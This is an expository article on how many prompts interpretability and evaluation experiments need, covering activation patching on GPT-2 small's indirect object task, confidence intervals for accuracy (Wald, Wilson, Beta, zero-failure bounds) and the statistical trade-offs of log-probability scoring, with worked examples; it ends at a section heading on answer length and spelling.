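# How many prompts an interpretability experiment needs: sample size, accuracy differences and patching effects

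## Prompt pairs, activation patching and what a sample of prompts stands for

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Much of the work on language models uses prompts. A researcher writes or generates short texts, records which word the model predicts next, changes something inside the model and sees how the prediction changes. Researchers sometimes use only a few prompts, such as eight or twenty, but draw a conclusion about the model in general.

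In one result of that kind, a change raises a model's score on twenty prompts from 70% to 85%, a net gain of three right answers (from 14 to 17). In another, a researcher copies the output of one small component from one run of the model into another run, and this restores half of the right answer, on average over eight pairs of prompts. That average could come from eight values near one half, or from four near 0 and four near 1. Both results are exact for the prompts tested. Whether they hold for other prompts depends on how much prompts differ from one another, how the researcher chose these ones, and which prompts the claim covers.

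### The running example

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has an obvious next word, "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called the task of predicting this word indirect object identification, and studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that is tiny by today's standards, performs it. They generated their prompts from 15 templates, which are sentence frames with slots for names, places and objects. The task has since become a standard test case because the answer is a single word and new results can be checked against a published account of the 26 components involved.

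GPT-2 small reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the network processes the text once and gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. The network has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. For instance, some heads in the late layers copy the name "Mary" from the start of the sentence to the end, which raises the logit of "Mary". The values that units such as heads produce on a given prompt are called activations.

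### Three runs of the model

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one detail. The clean prompt might be "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", with the answer "Mary", and the corrupted prompt the same sentence with "Mary gave the bag to", with the answer "John". Whatever the network does to recognise English, or to register that a name should come next, it does in much the same way on both, so that part drops out of the comparison. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay out the procedure as three forward passes:

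1. In the clean run, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the output.
3. In the patched run, the researcher runs it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites one activation, say the output of one attention head, with the value stored from the clean run. All later layers compute as usual from the altered value.

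If the output of the third run moves from "John" towards "Mary", the head carried some of the information that separates the two prompts. The researcher then repeats this for the next head and the next pair. *PatchLens* (2026) notes in an introduction for non-experts that research practice sweeps over layers, positions and prompt pairs. Covering all 144 heads takes 146 forward passes on one pair and 73,000 on the 500 prompts over which Zhang and Nanda average, so limiting computation is one legitimate reason for using few prompts.

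The patch can also go the other way, with a corrupted activation copied into the clean run. Restoring (also called "denoising") tests whether the clean activation is sufficient to bring the answer back, and disrupting ("noising") tests whether it is necessary to keep the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use a toy circuit to show why the two tests can give different results. If the answer requires both components A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, since B still holds its corrupted value, but disrupting either one breaks the answer. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but disrupting only one changes nothing. Real models contain both arrangements. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over copying the name only when the usual heads are disabled.

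How much the results differ between the two directions depends on the corrupted prompt. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked all the heads of a model by their average effect in each direction and compared the rankings (a correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation). On the indirect object task, the correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names. It was 0.51 when the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it fell as low as 0.15. They prove that the two directions estimate different causal quantities, so adding prompts will not make the estimates converge. A report of "the effect of head 9 in layer 9" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the direction and the kind of corruption.

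### The margin and normalised recovery

To put a number on "moves towards Mary", researchers commonly use the margin:

margin = log-probability of the right answer − log-probability of the wrong answer

A token's log-probability is its logit minus a term that is the same for every token in the vocabulary. That term cancels in the subtraction, so for single-token answers the margin equals the difference between the two logits. A margin of 0 means both names are equally probable, and a margin of 3.5 means the right one is about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. In a patching experiment, "right" refers to the clean prompt's answer in all three runs, so the corrupted run normally has a negative margin.

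Normalised recovery expresses the patched margin as a share of the gap between the other two:

normalised recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Recovery is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it restores the whole clean margin. For the John and Mary pair above, *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook for the interpretability library TransformerLens, reports margins of 3.337 in the clean run and −3.202 in the corrupted one. If patching a head brought the margin to 0.07, the recovery would be (0.07 + 3.202) / (3.337 + 3.202) = 3.272 / 6.539 = 0.50.

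So the head has restored half of the answer, as in the opening example, but a margin of 0.07 means that the two names are almost equally probable. A patch could produce this number by carrying the right information but not enough of it, or by disrupting whatever was favouring "John" and putting nothing in its place. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this and advise looking at the two answers separately. When the corrupted prompt reverses the answer, a recovery near one half deserves more suspicion than its size suggests.

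The formula gives a score below 0 if a patch makes matters worse than the corrupted run, and above 1 if it overshoots the clean run. Some heads in GPT-2 small do consistently push the output towards the wrong name. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) cuts the score off at 0 and 1 because its statistical guarantees need a bounded score, so a harmful head gets the same score as one with no effect. The result also depends on the order of dividing and averaging. Suppose a patch restores 6 of a gap of 8 in one pair, and 0.5 of a gap of 2 in another. The recoveries are 0.75 and 0.25, with an average of 0.50. The TransformerLens code averages the margins first and then divides, which gives 6.5 / 10 = 0.65 because the pair with the wider gap counts for more. Either method is defensible, but a paper should state which one it uses.

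### One pair, the pairs in hand, and the population

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) distinguishes three quantities; a phrase like "the effect of this head" could refer to any of them.

The effect on a single prompt pair has no measurement noise in the usual sense. As Asiaee points out, the network is deterministic once the prompt and the patch are fixed, so a second run gives the same number. But the effect can depend on peculiarities of that pair. Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that GPT-2 small has a built-in offset that raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", whatever the sentence, which is a third of a typical margin. The offset cancels if the researcher also runs each pair the other way round and averages the two results. The notebook's eight margins come from four sentences, each run once with each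 name as the right answer. The sentence about Dan and Sid gives 1.720 one way and 5.281 the other, and the one about Martin and Amy gives 2.601 and 5.767. The averages for the four sentences are much closer together, at 3.27, 3.25, 3.50 and 4.18.

Then there is the average over the pairs in hand, which is just as exact, for those pairs. The third quantity is the average over all the pairs the claim is about, and this one nobody observes. Statisticians call it the estimand, and the average over the pairs in hand is an estimate of it. In Asiaee's notation:

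μ = E[Δ(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

Here Δ is the normalised recovery, X is a prompt pair and I is an intervention (a choice of what to patch). D is the distribution of prompt pairs, Π is the distribution of interventions, and E is the average over pairs and interventions drawn from these distributions. If the claim concerns one head, Π puts all its weight on that head. If it concerns "a typical head in layer 9", Π must reflect how the experiment picks heads. An estimand for one head might be the average recovery from restoring head 9 of layer 9 at every position, over pairs from the 15-template generator, where the corrupted prompt changes the second mention of the subject to the other name.

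Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, takes the same view of benchmark scores and treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. A prompt generator makes that population concrete, since anyone can draw more prompts from it. But if a researcher writes eight sentences by hand, someone has to decide afterwards what population they represent, and no formula can check that they resemble random draws from it.

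The choice of population can outweigh everything else. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 indirect object prompts whose generator picks the object that changes hands from a list of eight. Accuracy was 79.7%. When the object was "the keys", however, the model failed on 42 of 45 prompts, against 19 of the other 255. Leave "the keys" off the list and accuracy is 92.5%; use nothing else and it is 6.7%. All three figures are correct, each for its own population. (The pattern was no fluke of one draw: with four other random seeds, the failure rate on "the keys" never fell below 75%.)

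A small sample can easily miss a problem that occurs only with keys. If each of the eight objects is equally likely, the probability that eight random prompts include no keys is (7/8)⁸, or 34%.

The estimand also includes the scoring method. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small favours the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, while Moghadasi and Ghaderi's figure is 79.7%. Wang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two names, whereas Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write freely and accepted only the right name as the first word. A prompt on which the model continues with "the" or "his" can pass the first test and fail the second.

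### Standard error, confidence interval, coverage and power

Once the estimand is clear, the remaining question is how far the estimate is likely to lie from it. The standard error answers this: it is the typical distance between the average from a sample and the average over the whole population. For n independent prompts,

standard error = standard deviation of the individual results / √n

The notebook's eight margins are 3.337, 3.202, 2.709, 3.797, 1.720, 5.281, 2.601 and 5.767. Their mean is 3.55 and their standard deviation is 1.37, so the standard error is 1.37 / √8 = 0.48. Wang and colleagues' mean over 100,000 examples, from a somewhat different set of sentences, was 3.56. Such close agreement was luck, since a difference of half a unit would have been ordinary.

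A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 3.55 ± 0.95, or 2.6 to 4.5. (With only eight prompts, 1.96 is too small a multiplier, and eight prompts from four sentences are not eight independent draws.) The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving the interval's width takes four times as many prompts. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues disrupted all 144 heads at once, the margin fell by an average of 3.68 ± 0.15 over 1,000 pairs. With the same variation between pairs, eight pairs would have given ± 1.7.

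The 95% describes the method, not any single interval. If a thousand laboratories each drew eight fresh prompts and computed an interval in the same way, a good 95% method would produce about 950 intervals that contain the population average. The share that contain it is the method's coverage. A method that rests on a false assumption may cover the average only 800 times in a thousand, and inspecting a single interval would not reveal this.

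The power of a planned experiment is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size, where "detect" usually means that the 95% interval excludes zero. Suppose that restoring a head truly raises the margin by 0.5 on average, and that the effect varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1.4. With 30 independent pairs, the standard error is 0.26 and the experiment detects the effect about half the time. With 62 pairs, it does so about 80% of the time, the level researchers conventionally aim for. Finding nothing with 30 pairs is therefore weak evidence that the head does nothing, because the experiment would miss a real effect of this size about half the time.

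## The uncertainty of an accuracy measured on few prompts

An accuracy is an average in which each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. Its standard error is easier to calculate than a margin's, because the accuracy alone determines how much the individual results vary.

Suppose a model gives the right answer on a fraction p of the population. A random prompt then scores 1 with probability p, which is 1 − p above the average, and 0 with probability 1 − p, which is p below it. The variance is the average squared distance from the average:

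p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Variances of independent results add up, so the number of right answers in n prompts has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get an accuracy divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of prompts. If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error with 20 prompts is √(0.16/20) = 0.089, or 8.9 percentage points. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves it, to 4.5 points with 80 prompts and 2.2 with 320. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so for any model, 1.96 standard errors is at most about 1/√n, which is 10 points with 100 prompts.

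Nobody knows p, so the usual 95% interval uses the measured accuracy p̂ in its place:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Textbooks call this the Wald interval. With few prompts, or with an accuracy near 0% or 100%, it works badly.

### How the ordinary interval fails

If a model gets 14 of 20 prompts right, the formula gives 50% to 90%, which looks reasonable. For 17 of 20 it gives 69.4% to 100.6%. For 20 of 20, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if twenty prompts had proved that the model never errs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show such impossible intervals on a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions and another of 15 competition mathematics problems. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. The 1.96 comes from that curve.)

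Their formulas imply that, with 14 or more prompts, the interval extends above 100% whenever the model makes one to three mistakes, and below 0% whenever it gives one to three right answers. For example, GPT-2 small answered 3 of the 45 prompts about keys correctly, which gives an interval of −0.6% to 14.0%. Here n is 45, not the 300 prompts in the whole experiment.

The interval also has a fault that is harder to notice than impossible limits. A lucky sample, with fewer mistakes than the model usually makes, produces a smaller standard error, so the interval is too short when its centre is too high. If a model with a true accuracy of 95% is tested on ten prompts, the chance that it answers all ten correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. The interval then shrinks to the single point 100% and misses the true accuracy, so its coverage is at most about 40%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in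 Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, measured 40.1% in simulations of this case.

Adding prompts can lower the interval's coverage. At a true accuracy of 90%, coverage is 94.7% with 29 prompts but only 80.9% with 30. One mistake in 29 puts the lower limit at 89.9%, just below the true accuracy, while one mistake in 30 puts it at 90.2%, so the interval misses the true accuracy. A single mistake is common at these sizes, so this small shift lowers coverage by about 14 points. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call this behaviour "chaotic" and warn against trusting the textbook rules for when the interval is safe.

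### Coverage in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues used simulations to test how often the ordinary 95% interval contains the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). At the small sizes, coverage was well below 95%. Even at 100 questions, the interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should.

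They also tested the bootstrap, which many researchers use when they distrust formulas. It draws n results at random from the n observed ones, allowing repeats, calculates the accuracy, and does this many times (here 10,000). The interval is the middle 95% of those accuracies. The bootstrap did no better at small n, because resampling can't add mistakes that the sample lacks. If all ten observed answers are right, every resample also consists of ten right answers, so the interval again has zero width, however many resamples are drawn.

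*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives coverage at more sample sizes. The synthetic tests use twelve true accuracies from 2% to 98%. The tests on real data draw small random subsets from large benchmark results and treat the full benchmark score as the true value. The Wilson interval, explained below, is included for comparison.

| Prompts | Ordinary, synthetic | Bootstrap, synthetic | Wilson, synthetic | Ordinary, real | Bootstrap, real | Wilson, real |
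|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 93.6% | 95.8% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 90.4% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 95.3% | 96.2% |

At 100 prompts, the ordinary interval contains the true accuracy 91.3% of the time on the synthetic data and 94.9% on the real data; Bowyer and colleagues report 92.5%. The figures differ because each is an average over a different mix of true accuracies. The synthetic mix includes many extreme accuracies, where the interval performs worst, so the synthetic columns are more relevant to a researcher who expects a model to get nearly everything right.

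With few results, statisticians often replace the multiplier 1.96 with a larger value from the t-distribution, such as 2.14 for 15 prompts. In Arawjo's synthetic tests, this raised coverage at 15 prompts only from 69.1% to 72.2%, because when every prompt gives the same result, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval has no width, whatever the multiplier.

### The Wilson interval

The ordinary interval estimates the standard error from the measured accuracy. The Wilson interval instead asks, for every possible true accuracy p, whether the measured accuracy lies within 1.96 of the standard errors that this p would produce. It contains all the values of p that pass:

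|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits:

(p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) ± z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)

The centre of the Wilson interval is the accuracy the model would have if z² ≈ 3.84 imaginary prompts were added, half answered correctly and half incorrectly. For 8 right answers out of 10, the centre is (8 + 1.92) / (10 + 3.84) = 0.717. The half-width is 0.227, so the interval runs from 49.0% to 94.3%. The ordinary interval for the same result runs from 55.2% to 104.8%.

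An interval this wide is consistent with models of very different accuracy. If the task is a choice between two names, a score of 8 out of 10 does not rule out guessing, because random guessing scores at least that high 5.5% of the time.

The imaginary prompts also give the interval some width when the model makes no mistakes. The lower limit is then n/(n + 3.84), which is 72% for ten right answers out of ten and 84% for twenty out of twenty.

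The Wilson interval's coverage can fall below 95%. The lowest in Anglin's simulations was 89%, at 11 prompts and a true accuracy of 95%. There, nine right out of eleven gives an upper limit of 94.9%, just below the true accuracy. Researchers who want a guarantee can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which covers the true accuracy at least 95% of the time at any n. It is wider, running from 44% to 97% for 8 out of 10. Anglin prefers the Agresti-Coull interval, a simpler relative of Wilson that adds two right and two wrong answers before applying the ordinary formula. For 8 out of 10 that gives 48% to 95%. A similar adjustment corrects the bootstrap. When Anglin added one right and one wrong answer to the data before resampling, coverage stayed at or above 95% at the sizes and accuracies tested.

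### The Beta posterior

Bayesian statistics reaches nearly the same numbers by another route. The researcher starts with a prior, a distribution that says how plausible each true accuracy is before the test. The uniform prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After s right and f wrong answers, the plausibility of a true accuracy θ is proportional to θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ, the chance of getting those answers if θ is the truth. This is a standard distribution:

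θ given the data ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + f)

The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the posterior distribution. For 8 correct answers out of 10, the distribution is Beta(9, 3) and the interval is 48.2% to 94.0%, with both ends within a point of Wilson's. A variant, the Jeffreys interval, adds 0.5 to each count instead of 1. Thulin (2013) gives its formula in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, and Brown and colleagues recommend it alongside Wilson for small samples.

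Wilson's 95% refers to coverage, whereas the Bayesian interval contains the true accuracy with 95% probability if one accepts the prior. Bowyer and colleagues judged both by coverage, and both came close to 95% even at small n. To test the usual objection that the prior is arbitrary, they simulated models whose accuracies cluster around 83% but still analysed the results with a uniform prior. The intervals were too wide when there was little data, but the excess soon shrank as the data grew.

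Either method takes a line or two of code in the Python library SciPy. For a single accuracy, there is little reason to prefer one over the other.

### The same 80% at different sizes

| Prompts | Right answers | Ordinary interval | Wilson interval | Wilson width, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 55.2% to 104.8% | 49.0% to 94.3% | 45.3 |
| 20 | 16 | 62.5% to 97.5% | 58.4% to 91.9% | 33.5 |
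| 50 | 40 | 68.9% to 91.1% | 67.0% to 88.8% | 21.8 |
| 100 | 80 | 72.2% to 87.8% | 71.1% to 86.7% | 15.5 |
| 200 | 160 | 74.5% to 85.5% | 73.9% to 85.0% | 11.0 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77.5% to 82.5% | 77.4% to 82.4% | 5.0 |

If a model's measured accuracy is 80% on 20 prompts, its true accuracy is probably between 58% and 92% (the 95% Wilson interval). At the same measured accuracy, going from 10 prompts to 50 narrows the interval by 23 percentage points, but going from 200 to 1,000 narrows it by only 6. The normal approximation, another common way to calculate the interval, differs from Wilson at 20 prompts by about 4 points at the lower end and 6 at the upper, but at 1,000 prompts by only about 0.1 points.

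The number of prompts needed for a given precision depends on the expected accuracy. Anglin calculated this number for the Agresti-Coull interval. A 95% interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points requires 245 prompts at an expected accuracy of 80%, 145 at 90% and 93 at 95%. An interval of plus or minus 2.5 points requires 983, 562 and 314 prompts, respectively.

All these figures assume independent prompts. Chandrahas (2026) states the same condition for both Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals in *evalci*, a Python library that calculates them. If the prompts are variations on a few sentences, the true uncertainty can be much larger.

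### No failures in n prompts

Sometimes a model makes no mistakes at all, and the question is how high a failure rate could still be hiding. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that the data do not rule out, at 95% confidence, makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.00, and for small q the logarithm of 1 − q is close to −q. One hundred prompts without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%. With very few prompts the approximation is too high. For eight prompts it gives 37.5%, while the exact formula gives 31%.

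When generating text freely, GPT-2 small failed on about 20% of the indirect object prompts described earlier. A model with a 20% failure rate gets eight random prompts all right 17% of the time, so eight successes are weak evidence that a behaviour is reliable.

To claim a success rate above 90% with 95% confidence, a researcher needs 29 prompts without a failure, since 0.9²⁹ is 4.7% and 0.9²⁸ is 5.2%. A claim above 95% takes 59 such prompts, and one above 99% takes 299. These are one-sided bounds, which put the whole 5% risk of error on the lower limit because the claim concerns only that limit. The lower end of a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval allows only a 2.5% risk, which raises the first requirement from 29 to 36 prompts.

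The calculation also assumes that the researcher chose the number of prompts in advance. If one of the 29 fails, replacing it and reporting 29 successes is not legitimate. A plan that allows one failure needs 46 prompts for the same claim. A researcher who wants to check the results along the way and stop when they look good enough needs an interval designed for repeated checking.

### When the ordinary interval is good enough

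Miller recommends the ordinary interval for evaluations, arguing that with many questions the central limit theorem applies to any score with finite variance, so bootstrapping is unnecessary. This fits Miller's advice that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the method works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but they object that specialised tests often have only tens or hundreds, and that large benchmarks often consist of small subtasks, which researchers should analyse separately. Both sides are right about the sizes they discuss, and the table above shows that the choice of interval matters little at 1,000 prompts and an accuracy of 80%.

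The ordinary interval is reliable only when the sample includes enough right answers and enough wrong ones, which even a large number of prompts does not guarantee. A model with a true accuracy of 99.9% makes no mistakes on 1,000 prompts 37% of the time, and the interval then has zero width, just as it did with ten prompts. Wang and colleagues' 99.3% on 100,000 examples includes about 700 mistakes, which is enough. If those examples are treated as independent draws, the ordinary interval runs from 99.25% to 99.35%. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the ordinary interval becomes reliable, since this depends on the case. A researcher who counts right answers does not need to know that size, because the Wilson interval takes no extra work and does no worse on large samples.

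The ordinary formula does apply more widely than Wilson's, which works only for results that are either right or wrong. As Miller presents it, it covers any average, including partial credit and the average margin of the previous section. Miller also extends it to questions that come in related groups.

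## Scoring answers by log-probability: which noise goes and which stays

Counting right answers ignores how strongly a language model prefers them. If "Mary" is the right answer, a model scores 1 whether it prefers "Mary" to "John" slightly or strongly. Forced-choice scoring can keep this difference because the researcher reads the probabilities of a fixed set of answers instead of letting the model write. Northeastern University's tutorial *Model-Written Evaluations for Interpretability Research* recommends forced-choice prompts because they concentrate the model's decision at one known position, where a researcher can patch activations. Whether the method also reduces the number of prompts needed depends on which measure the researcher reports.

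### From token probabilities to a score

For a prompt x, the researcher fixes the candidate answers and adds up the log-probabilities of each candidate's tokens:

S(c) = Σ log P(cₜ | x, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁)

Each token's probability is conditional on the prompt and on the candidate's earlier tokens. The candidate with the highest sum of token log-probabilities is the model's choice. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) uses the whole sum because the first token's probability alone often doesn't match what a model goes on to write.

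Suppose "Mary" has probability 0.6, "John" 0.2, and all other tokens share the rest. The sums are −0.51 and −1.61, so the model chooses "Mary" with a margin of 1.10. Over many prompts, the researcher can report one of three averages:

- the share correct, which is the share of prompts on which the right answer has the highest sum;
- the mean probability of the right answer, with the candidates' probabilities rescaled to add up to 1 (here 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75);
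- the mean margin, S(right) − S(wrong).

These are different quantities, and they can rank two models differently. Suppose model A gives the right name a rescaled probability of 0.6 on every prompt, while model B gives it 0.99 on 70% of prompts and 0.01 on the other 30%. A has the higher share correct (100% versus 70%), but B has the higher mean probability (70% versus 60%) and the higher mean margin (1.84 versus 0.41).

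Some researchers skip the rescaling and average the raw probability of the right answer, 0.6 in the example above. That number also rises when a model simply assigns more probability to names in general. If "Mary" goes from 0.3 to 0.6 and "John" from 0.1 to 0.2, the raw probability doubles, while the rescaled probability and the margin stay the same.

### Variation between prompts and variation between answers

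A model that writes its answers usually samples them at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Miller splits the score on prompt i into xᵢ, the model's average score on that prompt, and a random part with variance σᵢ². The variance of the average over n prompts is then

(Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]) / n

Var(x) measures how much prompts differ in difficulty. E[σᵢ²] is the average variance across repeated answers to the same prompt, and using the model's probabilities instead of sampling answers removes it.

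Miller's example assumes that the chance of a right answer is distributed uniformly from 0 to 1 across the prompts, which gives it a variance of 1/12. A single answer to a prompt with chance x of a right answer has variance x(1 − x), which averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 across the prompts. The last column of the table gives the approximate number of prompts needed for a 95% interval of ±10 percentage points.

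| Score on each prompt | Between prompts | Between answers | Total | Prompts for ±10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 96 |
| Average of four sampled answers | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/8 | 48 |
| Probability of the right answer | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12 | 32 |
| Most probable answer only | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 96 |

In this example, scoring by the probability of the right answer takes a third as many prompts as scoring a single sampled answer. Scoring only the most probable answer saves no prompts. It also removes sampling noise, but it rounds every probability above one half up to 1 and every probability below one half down to 0, which triples the variation between prompts. Forced-choice accuracy belongs in this last row, so switching to it from sampled answers would not reduce the number of prompts needed here.

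For the same reason, Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature (a setting that makes the most probable tokens even more likely) just to reduce noise. Lowering it can also change the quantity being measured. If a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across a set of two-answer questions, it gets 67% right on average when it samples and 75% when it always gives its top answer.

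The saving of two thirds depends on difficulty being spread evenly across prompts. The saving is smaller when the model is more confident, right or wrong, because there is less sampling noise to remove. If a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on four fifths of the prompts and a 5% chance on the rest, the variance of a sampled answer is 0.177, of which 0.130 comes from differences between prompts. Reading probabilities then reduces the number of prompts needed by only 27%.

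Repeating a run can reduce only the variation between answers to the same prompt. A forced-choice score doesn't vary between runs, so a second run adds no evidence about other prompts. If a researcher runs 20 prompts five times and enters the results as 100 observations, the calculated standard error is about 45% (1/√5) of the correct one. Sampled answers do vary between runs, but Miller warns against pooling them as independent observations too. The correct method is to average the scores for each prompt first, then calculate the standard error from those averages.

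### Averaging margins or counting signs

Since the share correct uses only the sign of each margin, it might seem that averaging the margins must always be more precise. If margins follow a normal distribution, it is. Let their mean be μ and their standard deviation σ, and suppose the researcher wants to know whether μ is above zero. The average of n margins has standard error σ/√n, so μ lies √n × μ/σ standard errors from zero. When μ is small, the share of positive margins is about 1/2 + μ/(σ√(2π)), with standard error 1/(2√n). Its distance from one half, in standard errors, is

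√(2/π) × √n × μ/σ

The distance is √(2/π), or 0.80, times as long when signs are counted. Since precision grows with the square root of n, counting signs needs π/2, or 1.57, times as many prompts as averaging margins. Statisticians call this an efficiency of 2/π, or 64%.

The loss grows as the model improves, because nearly all the margins come to have the same sign. If a researcher knows σ and estimates the mean margin from the share correct, they need 2.3 times as many prompts as averaging the margins would take for the same precision when the true accuracy is 84%, and 7.6 times as many when it is 97.7%.

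When the distribution of margins has heavy tails, with a few margins very far from the rest, counting can need fewer prompts than averaging. For any symmetric distribution with a mean close to zero, the efficiency of counting relative to averaging is 4σ²f(0)², where σ is the standard deviation and f(0) is the height of the distribution's curve at its centre. Extreme margins increase σ but don't necessarily lower f(0). For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, the efficiency is 2, so averaging needs twice as many prompts as counting. For a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, it is 1.62.

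One prompt is enough to cause trouble in a small sample. Imagine ten margins:

0.4, 0.7, 0.3, 0.9, 0.5, 0.6, −0.2, 0.8, 0.2, −9.2

The model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one on eight of the ten prompts, but the mean margin is −0.50, which favors the wrong answer. Without the last prompt, the mean is +0.47. That prompt also raises the standard error from 0.11 to 0.97, so the ordinary interval runs from about −2.4 to 1.4, too wide to tell which answer the mean favors. The median margin is 0.45, and the mean probability of the right answer is 55%. Because a probability lies between 0 and 1, no single prompt can move an average over ten by more than 10 percentage points.

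These numbers are all correct, but they support different claims. If the claim is about how often the model prefers the right name, the estimate is 80%, with a wide interval because there are only ten prompts. If it is about the average margin, the outlier belongs in the data, and ten prompts are too few. Deleting the outlier is legitimate only if its prompt is faulty, so it is useful to print the individual margins to see which prompt to check. Normalised recovery can also create outliers, because it divides by a gap that may be close to zero.

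### Continuous scores in two large comparisons

The evidence from real models mostly favours continuous scores. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate* (October 2026), Qian, Samuel and colleagues compared evaluation setups for base models, which are trained only to predict text. They tested 26 models with 2 billion parameters each at 11 checkpoints (saved stages of training), on 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. They judged a setup good if its scores rose during training, were well above chance, and ranked the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next.

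They then compared pairs of setups that differed in a single choice. The raw probability of the right answer won 93% of its comparisons with other scores, and accuracy won 6%. Small models are often close to chance, and even if the probability of the right answer rises steadily, their accuracy doesn't change until that answer becomes more probable than all the others.

In three larger models (7 to 9 billion parameters), the figures were 63% and 37%. Accuracy now did better than answer probability on one criterion, the steady rise during training (53% against 44%). Qian and colleagues treat this change as suggestive because it rests on three models. It fits the explanation that accuracy has room to change once a model is well above chance.

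*Signal and Noise*, by Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), covers 30 benchmarks and 375 models with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. It compares each benchmark's usual score, such as accuracy, with bits per byte. Bits per byte is the negative log-probability of the right answer, in bits, divided by the answer's length in bytes. "Signal" is the spread of scores between models, and "noise" is the variation between the last checkpoints of one training run, both relative to the average score. For the average over all 30 benchmarks, using bits per byte raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 10.0 to 31.5. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems that small models almost never solve, the ratio rose from 1.9 to 88.6.

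The researchers also tested whether a higher ratio leads to better decisions. They ranked models with 150 million parameters, trained on different datasets, and checked whether models with 1 billion parameters came out in the same order. Scoring in bits per byte improved the agreement on 90% of the benchmarks. When they used small models to predict the score of a model with 13 billion parameters, it reduced the error on 73.3% of the benchmarks. But it increased the prediction error on some, from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading test, and from 3.5% to 18.6% on Jeopardy, a set of quiz questions. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the ratio doubled but the rankings agreed slightly less often (72.7% of pairs, down from 73.3%).

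Neither study shows how many fewer prompts an experiment needs with a continuous score. Both measure noise as variation between checkpoints, whereas an interpretability experiment usually uses one finished model and a new sample of prompts. Bits per byte also leaves out the probabilities of the wrong answers. On the Mary and John task, it would improve if a model raised the probability of both names equally, even if the model were no better at telling them apart.

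### Answer length and spelling

The noise discussed so far comes from differences between prompts and averages out as n grows. Some decisions in forced-choice scoring affect all prompts in the same way, so adding prompts does not remove their effects.

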